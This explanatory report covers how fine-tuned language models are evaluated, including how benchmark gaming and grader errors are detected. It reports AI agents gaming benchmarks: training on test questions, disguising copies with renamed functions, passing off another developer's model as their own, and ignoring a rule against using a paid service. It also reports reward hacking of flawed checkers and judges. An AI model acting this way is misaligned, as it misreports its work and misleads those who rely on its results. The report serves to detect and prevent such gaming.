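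Distinctive language or phrasing can point to a teacher. Piskorz and colleagues told a 3-billion-parameter teacher to reason in Spanish and used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter student on science questions, without giving the student that instruction. In three of four set-ups, the student switched almost completely to Spanish. In the fourth, which combined the student's own answers with reverse KL, it kept reasoning mostly in English. They ran each set-up only once, but the result suggests that a developer can distil a model without passing on the teacher's most obvious habit. Finding a teacher's style is therefore more informative than not finding it. Even then, the style doesn't show who distilled the model, since the starting model may already have had it.

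A reader who has the weights can also examine a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) broke activations down into simpler features and compared an SFT model with several GRPO-type runs from the same base. SFT left a repeatable trace, a large part of which involved connections to a single feature. GRPO also changed the activations, but its effect on the features was no larger than the difference between two GRPO runs with different seeds. This analysis can therefore give evidence of SFT, but finding no trace doesn't show that RL was used. A reader would also have to train several models to measure the variation between runs.

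### What a trace is evidence for

Several weak traces together can still be weak evidence, because they often share a cause. Suppose the delivery company fine-tunes its model on the model's own correct function calls, at a very low learning rate. The tuned model would probably show little forgetting, remain close to the starting model and have few changed weights. All three traces would suggest RL, even though they resulted from two decisions about an SFT run. A reader who counted them as independent evidence would be far too confident that RL was used.

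The traces are more useful for checking a developer's account. If a developer says a model was specialised using only RL, but most of its bfloat16 weights differ from those of the stated starting model and it writes in another model's style, the reader has good reason to ask for the training records. The developer may have left out an SFT stage or named the wrong starting model.

Even knowing for certain which method was used wouldn't explain the gain. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using RL with random rewards, its score rose by 21 points. A reader who correctly identified the RL algorithm, GRPO, from the weights and outputs still couldn't tell whether the model had learned any mathematics from the reward. Similarly, finding traces of both methods in one model wouldn't show how much each had contributed.

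## How are benchmarks gamed in fine-tuning, and how is it detected?

With either method, part of a higher score may come from benchmark gaming. This means raising a benchmark score in ways that don't improve the ability it is meant to measure, such as training on the test questions. Human developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to see this happen. AI agents, which are language models that write and run code without human help, leave a log of every command, and several studies have used these logs to examine how agents behave when asked to raise a score.

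### Ten hours with one GPU

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a base model, a test and ten hours with one Nvidia H100 GPU. It used seven tests and four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 families. The agents could search the web and use any training method. The rules forbade them to train on test questions or answers, change the evaluation script or start from another model. A judge model read the code from each run, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

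The table gives the four models' average scores, in per cent. The few-shot column shows the models before fine-tuning, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and the last column shows the instruction-tuned versions released by the models' developers.

| Test | Untrained | Untrained, few-shot | Best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
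| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

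The best agent tripled the untrained score but beat few-shot prompting, the better baseline, by only 5 points. All of that lead comes from BFCL, the function-calling test. With the benchmark's own weights, BFCL adds about 5.5 points to the lead, and the other six tests together subtract about half a point.

Function calling rose so much because the base models were failing at something easy to teach. The part of BFCL used here gives the model a request and a function description, and asks for one call with exact argument values. Even with worked examples, three of the four base models scored zero. One of them, Qwen3-4B, solved 74% of the GSM8K problems when given examples, so it probably could work out what to call but didn't write the call in a form the scoring script could read. A short round of SFT can fix that. Rank and colleagues expect that agents can climb from 7.5% to around 30% mostly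 by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. The GPQA result fits this explanation, because its questions have four options and the agent only brought the models up to the 25% expected from guessing.

On BFCL, some agents beat the official models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own instruction-tuned version scored 67%. With SmolLM3-3B, an agent reached 91%, against 84% for the official version. The Gemma result doesn't show that the agent was better at fine-tuning in general, because it had to pass only one test, while Google had to make its model good at conversation, reasoning, programming and much else. The comparison is still reasonable for the delivery company, which needs only function calls, if its messages resemble BFCL's. A third reported win, 33% against 31% for Gemma on GPQA, could easily be chance, since each score on that test's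 448 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

These figures come from the March 2026 version of *PostTrainBench*. The version presented at the ICML 2026 conference reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent. The difference doesn't necessarily show progress, because the agents, the number of runs or the scoring may have changed between versions.

The benchmark provides little evidence about RL because every agent relied mainly on SFT. Only Claude agents tried GRPO, always after SFT. Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The agents focused on revising their SFT data and settings, and Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per task.

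### Test questions in the training data

The judge model raised 23 contamination flags against five agents. Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in 84 runs, and eight of those concerned HumanEval. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second with 21.6%, received none, although Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat.

The crudest method was to train on the test itself. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 GPQA questions ten times in its training data and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. On BFCL this was easier to do by mistake, because the public copy of the dataset stores the test questions in a split named "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used that split, including with three of the four base models over 12 runs. The same agent produced the 89% result for Gemma. Flagged runs receive the untrained model's score, so that run presumably passed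 the check, but its training data deserve a closer look than most.

Other agents copied test questions into their scripts and presented them as synthetic examples. Opus 4.6 labelled one set with the numbers of the BFCL questions it had copied. In another run it added the suffix `_custom` to function names from the test and left the descriptions, code and test cases unchanged. It also looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and generated training examples for those failures. Kimi K2.5 read HealthBench's grading criteria and wrote data to match them. Contamination also came from a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval.

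After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the agent Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished Qwen3-1.7B as its own work, and admitted this in a note in its script.

Explicit rules seem to prevent some of this cheating. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) reran PostTrainBench on HumanEval with and without four of its rules, including the ban on training on the test. Cheating occurred in none of the four runs with the rules and in four of the five without them. One of the cheating runs brought a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 99.4%, which is implausible for its size. These were single runs with different time limits, so the rates are rough.

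Rules don't remove the problem, though. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 later PostTrainBench runs by newer agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The benchmark's auditors had ruled on 90 of them and found cheating in 11. Eight of those 11 were among the 14 runs on BFCL, and none were among the 15 on AIME.

### Fraud, carelessness and repeated tuning

A developer commits fraud by knowingly using the test in a forbidden way and concealing it. The clearest sign of concealment in these records is renaming functions while leaving everything else unchanged. Training on a test split that someone else labelled "train", or on a public dataset without checking where its problems came from, is more likely to be carelessness.

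Repeated tuning is harder to recognise, because each step can look like ordinary development. PostTrainBench makes such tuning easy, because agents can run the evaluation script, which uses the actual test questions, as often as they like. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.7% on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems, trained again on more data and scored 37.3%. Much of that gain may be real, but the agent had used nearly the whole test to decide what to do next. Under the judge model's instructions, agents may look at test questions but may not train on them. Writing new training examples to cover the questions a model failed falls between the two, although Rank and colleagues count it as contamination.

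Shi and colleagues applied stricter rules, which also forbid keeping the seed with the best score or presenting a score on part of the test as a score on the whole test. Their method flagged 23 of the 91 runs, about twice as many as the auditors did. Of the 24 violations by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 22 involved writing training data from test questions, usually by repeatedly testing the model, reading its failures and writing examples to cover them. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 rarely broke the rules, and in three of their four violations they reran the same recipe with other seeds and kept the best result.

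A task in BAITBENCH shows how much repeated tuning can raise a score when there is nothing to learn. The features are random numbers and each label is a coin toss, so no model can expect to be right more than half the time on new data. In the smallest version, the public test has 20 rows. A random set of guesses gets 10 right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. An agent that tries 50 random sets and keeps the best can expect about 15 right, or 75%, but will still average 50% on new rows. With 20,000 rows, the same search would reach less than 51%. A large test therefore protects well against blind trial and error, but much less against a developer who reads the failed questions.

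The other two BAITBENCH tasks contain a real pattern and a shortcut. In one of them, rows belong to entities, such as users or devices, and the value to be predicted is

value = part predictable from the features + fixed offset of the entity + noise

In the entity task, the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can estimate an entity's offset from its training rows. This doesn't work on the hidden test, which contains only new entities. Across all three tasks, the judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven agents as gaming. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task and 16.3% on the coin-toss task. Warning agents against such shortcuts in the prompt lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

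The judges were instructed to count ordinary optimisation as gaming if the gain failed to carry over to the hidden test, whatever the agent intended, so the 57.1% is not a rate of fraud. Estimating an entity's offset is also sensible when the same entities will return. If the delivery company's regular customers appear in both its training and its test messages, a model may learn that one of them always means the warehouse when she writes "the usual place". This is useful for handling her messages, but it inflates the estimate of how well the model will do with new customers. BAITBENCH also uses tables of numbers instead of fine-tuned language models, so its rates may not apply to fine-tuning.

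Developers can also mistake random variation for improvement. Shi and colleagues gave agents the task of speeding up the training of a small language model, then compared the agents' conclusions about their experiments with the logged results. Only 16% of the experiments that agents read as improvements had beaten the best result so far, because rerunning the same configuration changed the outcome more than most new ideas did. The agents still built on 91% of these supposed improvements.

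Even a complete log may not show what an agent or a person intended. In one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that the rules forbade it to generate data with OpenAI's paid service, but after about seven hours it did so. Rank and colleagues think the rule had dropped out of the agent's context. In any of these cases, the score is unreliable whatever the intention, so someone choosing a model needs a new test. Intention matters more for deciding whether to trust the developer's other results.

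### When training on the test leaves no mark

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested whether an unusually high score reveals that a model was trained on the test questions. They took the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models and, for each of four datasets, trained one copy of each model on the training split and another on the test split, then scored both on the test split. The table gives the results for the 7B model in per cent. A teacher model wrote the reasoning used for SFT on the training split.

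| Dataset | Untrained | RL, training split | RL, test split | SFT, training split | SFT, test split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 42.0 | 64.2 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| DeepScaleR's training problems | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 23.5 | 36.8 |
| HeadQA (health care) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 35.5 | 52.2 |

With RL, seeing the test questions in advance made almost no difference to the score, probably in part because RL only reinforces correct answers that the model finds itself. The choice of training questions also mattered little, since RL on a tenth of the MATH training set reached 73.6%. A developer who ran RL on a test could therefore report a score that looks normal. The model might memorise more with longer training, as these runs went through the questions only five times.

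The SFT results are less reliable. Only one of the eight SFT scores in the table is higher than the untrained model's, so SFT mostly made the models worse. The HeadQA scores for SFT on the test split also match the untrained scores to two decimal places at both model sizes, which suggests a copying error. The MATH result still fits what we would expect from a method that shows the model the answers.

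Chen and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can no longer show whether RL has taught a skill that generalises. The results are also consistent with RL generalising well to questions of the same kind. In either case, a test split drawn from the same source as the training data can't show how the model will do on a different kind of question.

### What each check can expose

Reading the training data and code exposes the most, sometimes including intent. Almost everything known about the PostTrainBench violations comes from this. But such reading depends on complete records. Shi and colleagues' method flagged 10 of the 11 runs where auditors had found cheating, and missed the one whose data-preparation script was never logged. Reading code also won't reveal that a public dataset already contains test questions. A record is easier to trust if the developer can't change it afterwards. For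 this purpose, *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) describes storing a digital fingerprint of every data source, so that an auditor can later confirm which data a run used.

An overlap search looks for word sequences that appear in both the training data and the test. It finds direct copies quickly, but the result depends on what it searches for. In the run with the 150 HumanEval problems, Opus 4.5 wrote a filter in good faith that removed any training example defining a function with one of about 70 names used in the test. The test has 164 problems, so the list was incomplete, and adding the suffix `_custom` to a copied problem's function name would have got it past the filter. A search for the problem descriptions would have caught that copy. No text search reliably catches paraphrases, translations or new examples written to cover questions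 the model failed. Developers also can't search a starting model's pretraining data if its makers haven't released it.

A substituted model can be detected by comparing its weights with those of known models. Kimi K2.5's submission would have matched the public Qwen3-1.7B exactly. If somebody has trained the substitute a little further, its weights should still be closer to the public model's than to the base model's, especially after RL, which often leaves most stored weights unchanged. The comparison can't detect test questions in the training data, or training on another model's answers, since that doesn't copy the other model's weights.

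Fresh questions can expose gaming without any access to the data or weights. New questions may simply be harder, so the developer should also test a model that can't have been gamed and compare the two drops:

excess drop = (old score − new score) for the trained model − (old score − new score) for the comparison model

If the trained model falls from 85% on the old questions to 70% on new ones, and the starting model falls from 50% to 45%, the excess drop is 10 points. The comparison is rough when the two models start from very different scores. An excess drop can result from training on the test, repeated tuning against it, or memorising its questions during pretraining, and you can't tell which from the size of the drop. If the new questions come from the same templates as the old ones, a model that has learned only those templates will also do well on them.

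Rewording the old questions takes less work and keeps the difficulty roughly the same. It tests whether the score depends on the exact wording, though the partial-prompt probe described earlier tests this more directly. A model that learned the answers from paraphrased questions may still reproduce them when the questions are reworded.

Counterfactual questions change a rule so that a remembered answer becomes wrong. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite MATH problems this way, for example by changing the order of arithmetic operations. Their RL-trained 7B model scored 74.8% on the ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones, and the 3B model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In one example, the model used the normal order of operations instead of the new one. A human check of 50 rewritten problems found about 5% unsolvable, far too few to explain the fall. But without the untrained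 models' scores on the rewritten problems, we can't tell whether RL caused the weakness. A model trained without any gaming may also do badly on them, because following an unfamiliar rule is a separate skill.

Renaming the objects in a question is a milder change. The delivery company could rename `reschedule_delivery` to `move_dropoff` in both the prompt and the expected answer, to catch a model that writes the old name from memory. BAITBENCH uses new entities for the same purpose. The typical prediction error rose between the public and hidden tests by about 1.0 in the runs classed as gaming and by 0.01 in the others. The judges saw these figures before classifying the runs, so the contrast partly reflects how they classified them. Renaming won't catch a model that has learned a test's recurring sentence patterns but still uses the names in the prompt.

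*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes equalising models' familiarity with a test before comparing them, by giving each model the same RL training on the test questions without their answers. Models trained this way on one half of MATH-500 scored almost as well on the other half, so they hadn't merely memorised the training questions. This method can make comparisons fairer, but it doesn't identify which models had already been trained for the test.

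The best way to prevent repeated tuning is to use a test that the developers open only once. The delivery company could set aside 500 messages and have somebody outside the project keep them. The developers would use other messages to choose prompts, data, seeds and checkpoints, then score the final model on the 500 and report the result whatever it is. The test won't help if copies of its messages are also in the training data, so someone has to remove duplicates first. If the model will have to serve new customers, the test and the training data must not share customers either. If the developers change the model because of a disappointing score, they need another 500 messages to test it again.

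## When developers write and grade their own test, what does the result show?

The delivery company's 500 held-back messages are a self-made evaluation, one in which the people who trained the model also chose the questions, the grading or the models it was compared with. For a specialised model there is often no alternative. No public benchmark contains the company's function names or its customers' habits, and public scores may not carry over. The 0.6B model that Laskar and colleagues trained gained 20 points on one function-calling test and almost nothing on two others. An unpublished test also can't have leaked into a model's pretraining data. A self-made test may therefore be the most relevant evidence available, but its maker makes many decisions that readers can't see, and several of them can unintentionally favour the trained model.

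### Questions, rivals and the choice of test

Suppose the company has too few real messages, so it asks a large model to write 5,000, trains on 4,500 and tests on the other 500. No message is in both sets, but the same large model wrote them all. If its messages always include an order number and never ask for two things at once, the trained model has had 4,500 examples of this pattern, and the models it is compared with have had none. The score then measures how well the trained model handles the large model's messages. It may not hold for customers who misspell things, change their minds halfway through or forget the order number.

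Poor instructions can also put rival models at a disadvantage. A general model with a one-line prompt has to guess whether "the end of the week" means Friday or Sunday at this company, while the trained model has learned it from examples. In the GEPA experiments, better instructions alone raised Qwen3 8B's score on HotpotQA by 20 points, so a careless prompt for a rival can create a bigger lead than most developers report. Worse tools, such as a search that returns fewer results, can also disadvantage a rival.

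If a developer builds five tests and publishes only the one with the trained model's biggest lead over its rival, luck inflates the result, as it does when a developer reports only the best of ten checkpoints. If the two models are equally good and each lead has a standard error of 3 points, the published lead will average about 3.5 points. Dropping a test because its questions "turned out to be bad" has the same effect if the developer decides this after seeing the scores.

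All of this applies equally to SFT and RL, but grading affects them differently. SFT copies the habits of whoever wrote the example answers, and a judge model related to that writer may score answers with those habits higher. RL reinforces whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers it accepts by mistake.

### Judges that favour their own students

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured what happens when the judge is related to the teacher. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then used SFT to train a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged pairs of students on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

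The leakage score compares a student's win rate before its own teacher with its average win rate before both teachers in the pair:

leakage = (win rate before own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

The score is the average of this over the two students. For two Mistral students, one trained on GPT-4o's answers and the other on Gemini's, it was 23.6%. If the students were equally good overall, each would have won about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher was the judge and 38% when the other teacher was. A developer who trained a model on GPT-4o's answers could therefore see it win or lose the same contest depending on which teacher graded it.

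The effect was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama (−0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen), but every pair that included Gemini scored at least 16%. No people graded these comparisons, so the measure can't separate bias in a judge from a different but defensible idea of a good answer. It does show how much the result depends on the choice of judge.

A looser relationship between teacher and judge reduced the effect. The table shows the results for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

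| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9 |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8 |

The second row matters for developers who download a teacher model, because they may pick one that seems unrelated to the judge without knowing that it was trained on the judge's answers.

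Small models seem particularly prone to this. Within the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, the smallest students Li and colleagues tested, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, had the highest leakage scores. The researchers suggest that such models mainly learn surface features that recur in the training answers, such as formatting. Other results support this. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82% of the time. In a separate test with a newer Gemini model as a judge, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style while keeping the content. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming.

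The training method also made a large difference. When the students instead used DPO to learn from the teacher's choices between pairs of the students' own answers, the leakage score was only 5.2%. They had no teacher-written text to imitate, which probably explains most of the drop. RL with fresh rollouts would share that advantage, though the study didn't test it. But in RL the judge may grade tens of thousands of answers during training, and a model can learn the judge's preferences from those grades alone.

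### Errors that RL can exploit

Gupta and Joshi, whose review covers 58 studies of mistakes by automatic graders, conclude that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it happens. Let FP be the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts, and FN the share of right answers that it rejects. If the mistakes are random, a wrong answer earns an average reward of FP and a right one earns 1 − FN. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only the difference between the two can teach the model anything:

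J = 1 − FP − FN

Reversing the rewards for 40% of questions gives J = 0.2, and reversing them for 50% gives J = 0. This fits the earlier result, in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500 with 40% reversed but learned nothing with 50% reversed. The formula is only a guide, though, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, when J was still 0.4. In a programming experiment that held J at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most of the grading mistakes were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without mistakes.

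A model can exploit a checker's mistake if the mistake depends on something the model can put in its answers. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, researchers gave the checker a flaw that made it accept any answer containing a particular word. The model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. Once a single rollout contains the word, GRPO makes the word more common in the next batch. But when the flaw worked only half the time, the model never learned to use it.

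Checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting right answers, which is less dangerous than accepting wrong ones. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers. Much of the gap came from trivial differences in formatting. One configuration rejected half of the answers that differed from the reference only in spacing or punctuation, while another rejected 4.4%. The study also found that one checker accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%.

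When developers write their own test, a checker that rejects some correct answers can still favour their model if the same checker supplied the reward during training. Their model has learned to use the notation that the checker accepts, which competing models haven't.

Judge models tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones (J = 0.90), while a judge model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones (J = 0.50). Some of these wrong answers are accepted because of simple surface features, which a model can learn to produce during RL. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 training runs with a judge on MATH problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In another, 94% of a model's outputs became the same stock phrase.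 The reward in such a run is very high, and the score on a test graded by the same judge would be too.

Before these training results, researchers had already shown that a model can score well on an automatic benchmark without answering the questions. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every question and achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

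Reward can also rise well above true quality without any collapse. In a study of programming, the unit tests let some wrong programs pass. Training with these tests gave a reward 8.37 points higher than training with stricter ones, but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps, so the model hadn't learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. The weaker tests did little harm to the training, but a developer who published the reward as a score would overstate the model's performance by about eight points.

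A grader can also apply the wrong criteria correctly. Gupta and Joshi describe medical question-answering models trained on rubrics, which list the points a good answer should contain. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited points that were undeserved rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge, but when judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78% of prompts. The company would have the same problem if it rewarded polite confirmations without checking whether the parcel went out on the right day.

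### An email agent that beat o3

OpenPipe, a company that makes software for training agents, provides a well-documented example of a self-made evaluation. In 2025 it announced that it had trained Qwen2.5-14B "to beat o3 at email retrieval", o3 being an OpenAI reasoning model. The agent, ART·E, searches an inbox and reads messages to answer questions such as when a colleague is moving to another city. OpenPipe's Kyle Corbitt described the project in a conference talk, and AI Engineer's *How to Train Your Agent* (2025) gives a written version. ART·E was right 96% of the time and o3 90%. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B was right about 40% of the time.

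The inboxes came from Enron, a failed energy company. About 500,000 of its emails became public during investigations. A language model wrote the questions. In *How to Train Your Agent*, Corbitt says his team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro batches of 20 emails and asked it for realistic user questions and their answers, but the project's own write-up names GPT-4.1 instead. A filter then removed unrealistic questions, which left a few thousand. According to ZenML's *Building ART·E* (2025), a summary of that write-up, the team used 20 inboxes for training and 8 for testing.

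Another language model graded the agent's answers by comparing them with the reference answers. The team used these grades to evaluate the models and as the main part of the reward. GRPO therefore trained ART·E to give answers that the grader would mark correct, while o3 had only its prompt. The reference answers limit this bias, because the grader only has to decide whether two short statements agree. Preference leakage is also unlikely to explain much of the result, since the questions are factual and ART·E learned from its own attempts. If familiarity with the question writer's style helped any model, it may have helped the rivals, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1.

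The lead over o3 may rest on only a few questions. The 96% comes from a validation curve, and ZenML reports that validation used 100 questions. On 100 questions, ART·E would have failed 4 and o3 would have failed 10. If o3 also failed the 4 questions ART·E failed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. If they failed entirely different questions, the figure would be 18%. The team also ran 15 training jobs while adjusting the settings, and any choice based on these validation questions would favour ART·E a little more. The rise from 40% to 96%, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

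The published question set, *enron emails sample questions*, lists each question with its answer, source emails and a realism score. It has two weaknesses that aren't visible in the summary figures. First, the wording can make the search easier. One question is, "What is the size and assumed start date for cavern #2 at Sorrento?" The reference answer also contains the odd phrase "assumed start date", which probably comes straight from the email. A writer who has the email open borrows its words, so a keyword search is easier than it would be for someone who only half remembers the message. Second, some questions overlap. Two concern the date of the same public meeting in San Diego and share a source email, so 100 questions may provide less information than 100 independent ones.

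Every question was also written from an email that contains the answer. Corbitt reports that ART·E made up answers less often than any prompted model, and attributes this to a reward that penalised wrong answers more than "I don't know". That result is useful, but the test can't show what the agent does when the inbox doesn't contain the answer, which must happen often with real users.

Corbitt is unusually open about how a reward can mislead. In another project, the reward for solving word puzzles rose suddenly around step 40 because the model had found a gap in the checker that gave perfect scores to invalid solutions. An engineer had thought the model had learned the game. A model that wrote headlines learned to give every article the same sensational title, because a reward model predicted that the title would be popular. His team discovered both problems by reading the outputs. He also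 recommends getting the best possible performance from prompted models before training anything, although the accounts of ART·E don't show how much work went into o3's prompt.

Training made a small model much better at this task, though Corbitt suggests that the sharp early rise came from learning how to call the tools. The cost saving is also convincing, because it doesn't depend on the judge. A thousand searches cost $55 with o3, $8 with OpenAI's smaller o4-mini and roughly 80 cents with ART·E. The 6-point lead in accuracy is less certain. The comparison also had no SFT arm, so it can't show that RL was necessary. To test that, OpenPipe could have trained another copy of Qwen2.5-14B on o3's successful searches, of which there would have been plenty.

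An outsider can repeat much of this, because the company released the model, the code and the questions. However, the public set covers 40 inboxes, while ZenML mentions 28, so it isn't obvious which questions belong to the test. The email example in OpenPipe's current documentation wouldn't reproduce the 2025 result, because it trains a newer model, Qwen3 14B, with a different reward. *ToolBrain* (2025) describes an outside team that borrowed the approach to train 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on Enron emails, but this doesn't test the claim about o3. The team's untrained agent often failed because its code contained syntax errors, so part of any improvement would come from learning to write valid code.

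### Making a private test believable

The company can fix shared authorship by splitting its data by source. Besides holding back whole customers, it can hold back messages it collected in a different way. If a language model wrote the training messages, the test messages should come from real customers. OpenPipe's split by inbox was sensible, but Enron's employees wrote to one another, so the same message can appear in both a training inbox and a test inbox. An inbox from another company would have been a harder and more informative test.

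Tu and colleagues recommend using a program instead of a judge model wherever a program can check the result. They warn that small changes to a judge's set-up, such as the order of the options or the position of the instructions, can change scores by as much as the gains developers report. If a judge is unavoidable, the developer should vary these details and publish how much the result changes.

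A second judge helps only if it is independent of the first. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of distilling models below 1 billion parameters, used three judges from different companies, none from the teacher's or student's model family. The judges saw the answers under shuffled, anonymous labels and compared them with the source article, because comparing them with the teacher's answer would have rewarded imitation. A finding counted only if it held for each judge separately. Even judges chosen this way can make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judge models together provide about as much information as two independent votes. They also describe models that were trained to score well with a reasoning judge and then produced answers that fooled a separate, supposedly more reliable judge meant to catch such gaming.

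People therefore need to grade at least a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote each one or what the judge decided. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a similar check of an automatic verifier. Two people independently graded each output without seeing the intended label or the verifier's decision, and a further step resolved their disagreements.

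The sample has to include answers from every model, because the judge may treat them differently. Suppose the company's model and a rival are both right 70% of the time, and the judge rejects 5% of right answers from each. It accepts 10% of the rival's wrong answers but 30% of the company's, because the company trained its model against this judge. The rival then scores 69.5% and the company's model 75.5%, a 6-point lead between two equally good models. With the error rates from blind grading, the company can correct each score:

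corrected score = (judge's score − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

This gives (0.755 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 70% for the company's model and (0.695 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 70% for the rival. If the company had estimated the error rates only from its own model's answers and applied them to both models, the false lead would have grown to 9 points.

A fair comparison would put as much effort into the rival models as into the trained one. Somebody would get the same training messages, the same tools and a few days to write the best possible prompt for each rival, using some of those messages as worked examples. The company should also finalise the test and the list of rivals before it sees any scores.

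Publishing the questions and every model's outputs lets others regrade them with little effort, which is enough to reveal a lenient judge or a badly prompted rival model. This is difficult for the delivery company because its messages contain names and addresses, and a published test may end up in the training data of later models. The company could release a sample with the personal details replaced, and let an outside group run the full test on its own machines. Rerunning the released model on the same questions would show whether the score is reproducible. If the outside group collected new messages and did its own grading, it would also test the company's choice of questions and judge.

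## What evidence should a fine-tuning success claim come with?

How much evidence a developer needs depends on the claim. Showing that RL produced a gain, or that the gain will carry over to new customers, takes much more evidence than showing that a model scored 88% on one test. Yet many announcements offer a single test score as evidence for all three claims.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

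Each row of the table builds on the evidence in the rows before it, except that a developer can show that a gain carries over to new cases without knowing which method caused it.

| Claim | Least evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The score rose on this test | Both models' results on the same questions with the same code, the exact starting checkpoint, and the number of questions that changed in each direction |
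| The model does the task better | A regrade that ignores format, a count of unanswered questions, and test questions that played no part in training or development |
| Training beat the cheaper options | The starting model with the best prompt the team could write, and rival models with equally good prompts |
| RL (or SFT) caused the gain | Runs with SFT alone, RL alone and continued SFT, each repeated |
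| The gain carries over to new cases | A test from a source that supplied no training data and, for a claim about the method, a second model family |

Poor record-keeping can invalidate even the weakest claim. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, compared a 30-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO, and at first measured a 40-point gain on AIME 2025 because they had used the wrong SFT checkpoint as the starting model. With the right one, the gain was 1.5 points. Nearly all the baseline scores had matched, so they did not reveal the error. The researchers found it from the model path recorded with the test run.

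The same project shows that a real rise in the score can be weak evidence of improvement at the task. The model's MATH score rose by 35 points. It put 55% of its answers in the required box before training and 92% afterwards, while accuracy among the boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. Boxing accounts for 95% of the gain. Raj and colleagues did not regrade the unboxed answers, so the real improvement in mathematics is unknown. Publishing strict and lenient scores side by side avoids this uncertainty, as *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) does. In that paper, SFT on 7,377 school mathematics problems taught a model to mark its final answer in a particular way, but the lenient scores showed that it had also become considerably worse at solving the problems.

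A claim that training beat the cheaper options can mislead if little effort went into making those options work well. This problem also occurs outside language modelling. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed that machine learning solved a class of equations faster than ordinary numerical methods. In 60 of them, the ordinary methods' results were worse than they should have been.

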